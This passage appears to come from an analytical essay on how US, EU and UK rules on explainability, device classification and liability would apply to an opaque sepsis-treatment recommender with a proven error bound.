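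A black box can produce an explanation of that kind. The hospital could run the sepsis system again with a lactate reading of 2 instead of 4 and report that it would then have recommended fluid. This answer is accurate because it comes from the system itself and not from an imitation, but it doesn't show why lactate matters or whether it should. An error bound would not explain an individual recommendation, because it is the same for every patient it covers.

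The right to an explanation in the second judgment belongs to people subject to automated decisions, so a patient loses it if her doctor actually makes the decision. The doctor is then supposed to give the reasons, but may not know why the software gave the advice that influenced the decision.

The law firm DLA Piper thinks data-protection law and the AI Act are converging on practical expectations for human intervention. It advises organisations to record overrides and look for patterns of disagreement. In a hospital, such records could also help show whether doctors are making decisions themselves.

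### The British expert group

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of the AI Act. An expert group for its device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, considered explainability in 2025. Regulators in the group favoured explanations of the whole model, while clinicians wanted reasons specific to the patient.

Regulators and doctors need different explanations because they make different decisions. A regulator decides once whether a product may be used on thousands of patients, and an explanation of the whole model could reveal a fault like the asthma rule before the product reaches them. A doctor deciding how much fluid to give needs to know whether the system accounted for the swelling in her patient's legs. The FDA's recommendations for independent review include both kinds of information.

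### An opaque sepsis recommender with a proven bound

Suppose a company sells a neural network that recommends a fluid volume and a vasopressor dose every four hours. It gives no reasons. The company has shown, with 95% confidence, that no more than 5% of the recommendations are unsafe, where "unsafe" means that a panel of specialists would reject the dose. The company also sells a slower product with the same kind of bound, which lists several fluid options each morning for stable patients. The American conditions would treat the two products differently:

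| Condition | Four-hourly recommender | Morning fluid list |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Doubtful, because repeated vital signs may form a pattern | Met if it uses one set of daily laboratory results |
| Information | Probably met if doctors accept that every input is relevant | Probably met |
| Recommendation | Not met, because it names one treatment | Met, because it lists options |
| Independent review | Not met, because the decision is urgent | Depends on what counts as the "basis" |

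The FDA treats hourly readings of oxygen and heart rate as a pattern, but not routine vital signs from separate encounters. Readings every four hours fall somewhere in between, so it is unclear whether they count as a pattern.

The leniency towards single recommendations would not help the four-hourly product. It applies only where one option is appropriate, and in septic shock a competent doctor might choose either more fluid or a vasopressor. It also requires the software to meet the review condition, which an urgent tool can't do. For similar reasons, the FDA lists a program that raises an alarm for sepsis as a device. Even with an excellent explanation, the product would still be a device, because the FDA assumes that the doctor has no time to read it. The FDA's reviewers would then assess the bound as evidence.

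The morning list is closer to one of the FDA's examples of exempt software, a program that interprets a hospital patient's daily blood results and suggests several intravenous fluids. The status of the bound matters in this case.

The company could argue that the bound is part of the basis because the FDA asks for validation results and a description of the data. A doctor can check whether the calibration patients resemble hers, and the hospital can audit the 5% figure. The company could also argue, following London, that much of medicine has no better basis.

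The opposing argument rests on the statute's references to the basis for "such recommendations" and to decisions about "an individual patient". The 5% figure is the same for every patient, so it gives a doctor no basis for reviewing a particular list. A low figure might even encourage her to rely primarily on the software, which the review condition is meant to prevent.

The closest FDA example supports this objection. It describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. The developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten sites and provided a summary of its performance, but the FDA still classes it as a device. The program doesn't adequately disclose its inputs, doctors can't tell whether the results would apply to their own patients, and they have no information about the key variables behind a recommendation. The FDA relies on these failings "taken together", so the example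 doesn't settle whether a product that fixed the first two would still need to identify the key variables.

The objection seems stronger. A bound is probably part of the basis but not enough. The company would have a better case if it also listed the inputs, flagged missing data and showed how doctors had treated the most similar past patients, much as the chemotherapy program identifies the closest studies. This would give the doctor information specific to her patient without revealing how the network works. She might notice, for example, that none of the similar patients had heart failure.

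The FDA does not say how low an error rate should be, whether a proven bound deserves more weight than an ordinary test result, or how faithful an explanation has to be. A product with a post hoc ranking of "key variables" that misdescribes its network might look more reviewable than a competitor's product that offers only a bound.

Under the AI Act, both products would probably be high-risk devices, and the bound would fit naturally among the accuracy figures that Article 13 requires. The company would also have to disclose foreseeable circumstances that could invalidate the bound, such as a new laboratory analyser or an influx of transplant patients. Under Article 14, it would have to help doctors read the figure as an average.

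It is less clear whether a doctor can "interpret" an output if she knows what it means and how often it is wrong, but not why the system produced it. The company would say she can, and note that explanation is required only "where applicable". A critic would reply that overseers are expected under Article 14 to detect unexpected performance, which a doctor can hardly do if every recommendation looks equally well supported. The articles don't define "interpret", so standards bodies or courts will probably have to decide.

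### Who is liable

None of these rules settles who must compensate a patient after bad advice. A claim against the doctor usually depends on whether she acted as a reasonably competent colleague would have. A court could consider the error bound, but the bound would not decide the case.

Suppose the system recommends more fluid for a patient whose legs are visibly swollen, and the doctor gives it. Pointing out that the system is right 95% of the time would be a weak defence, because the hospital expected her to use information that the system lacked. Her defence would be stronger if nothing at the bedside had suggested a problem and the dose was within accepted practice.

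If she overrides the system and the patient dies, the family's lawyer could use the same figure against her and ask why she rejected advice that is safe 19 times out of 20. Her best answer would be a reason she recorded at the time, such as the swelling. An explanation showing that the system's advice did not account for the swelling would support her, but an opaque system would not provide one.

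The standard of care makes unusual advice risky for a doctor to follow. If the patient dies, she has to justify departing from what her colleagues do, whereas she could have defended ordinary treatment as common practice. But a system like the AI Clinician can improve on doctors only where it differs from them, so liability may discourage doctors from using it where it might help most. A successful randomised trial could change this by making the system's advice part of accepted practice, but a bound calculated from old records probably would not.

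A hospital may be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own mistakes, such as buying an unsuitable system, failing to train staff or ignoring an audit that found twice the promised number of errors. In the EU, from August 2028, a patient's lawyer could also cite a breach of Article 26 of the AI Act if the doctor had no real authority to override the system.

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 treats software as a product and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. An injured patient will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. A court can presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claim is likely to be true. Makers of opaque systems therefore bear some of the legal risk of that opacity. The European Commission withdrew a separate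 proposal on AI liability in 2025, so national law will continue to govern most claims based on negligence.

A proven bound could help either side in such a case. If the maker promised that at most 5% of recommendations would be unsafe and an audit finds 10%, the patient has good evidence of a defect. If the audit finds 4%, the maker can argue that the product worked as described and that hospitals knew some advice would be wrong. The doctor may also have acted reasonably, because nothing warned her that this recommendation was one of the 4%. The patient might then have nobody to claim from, except in countries with no-fault compensation, such as New Zealand, or where the hospital had agreed in advance to cover harm within the limit.
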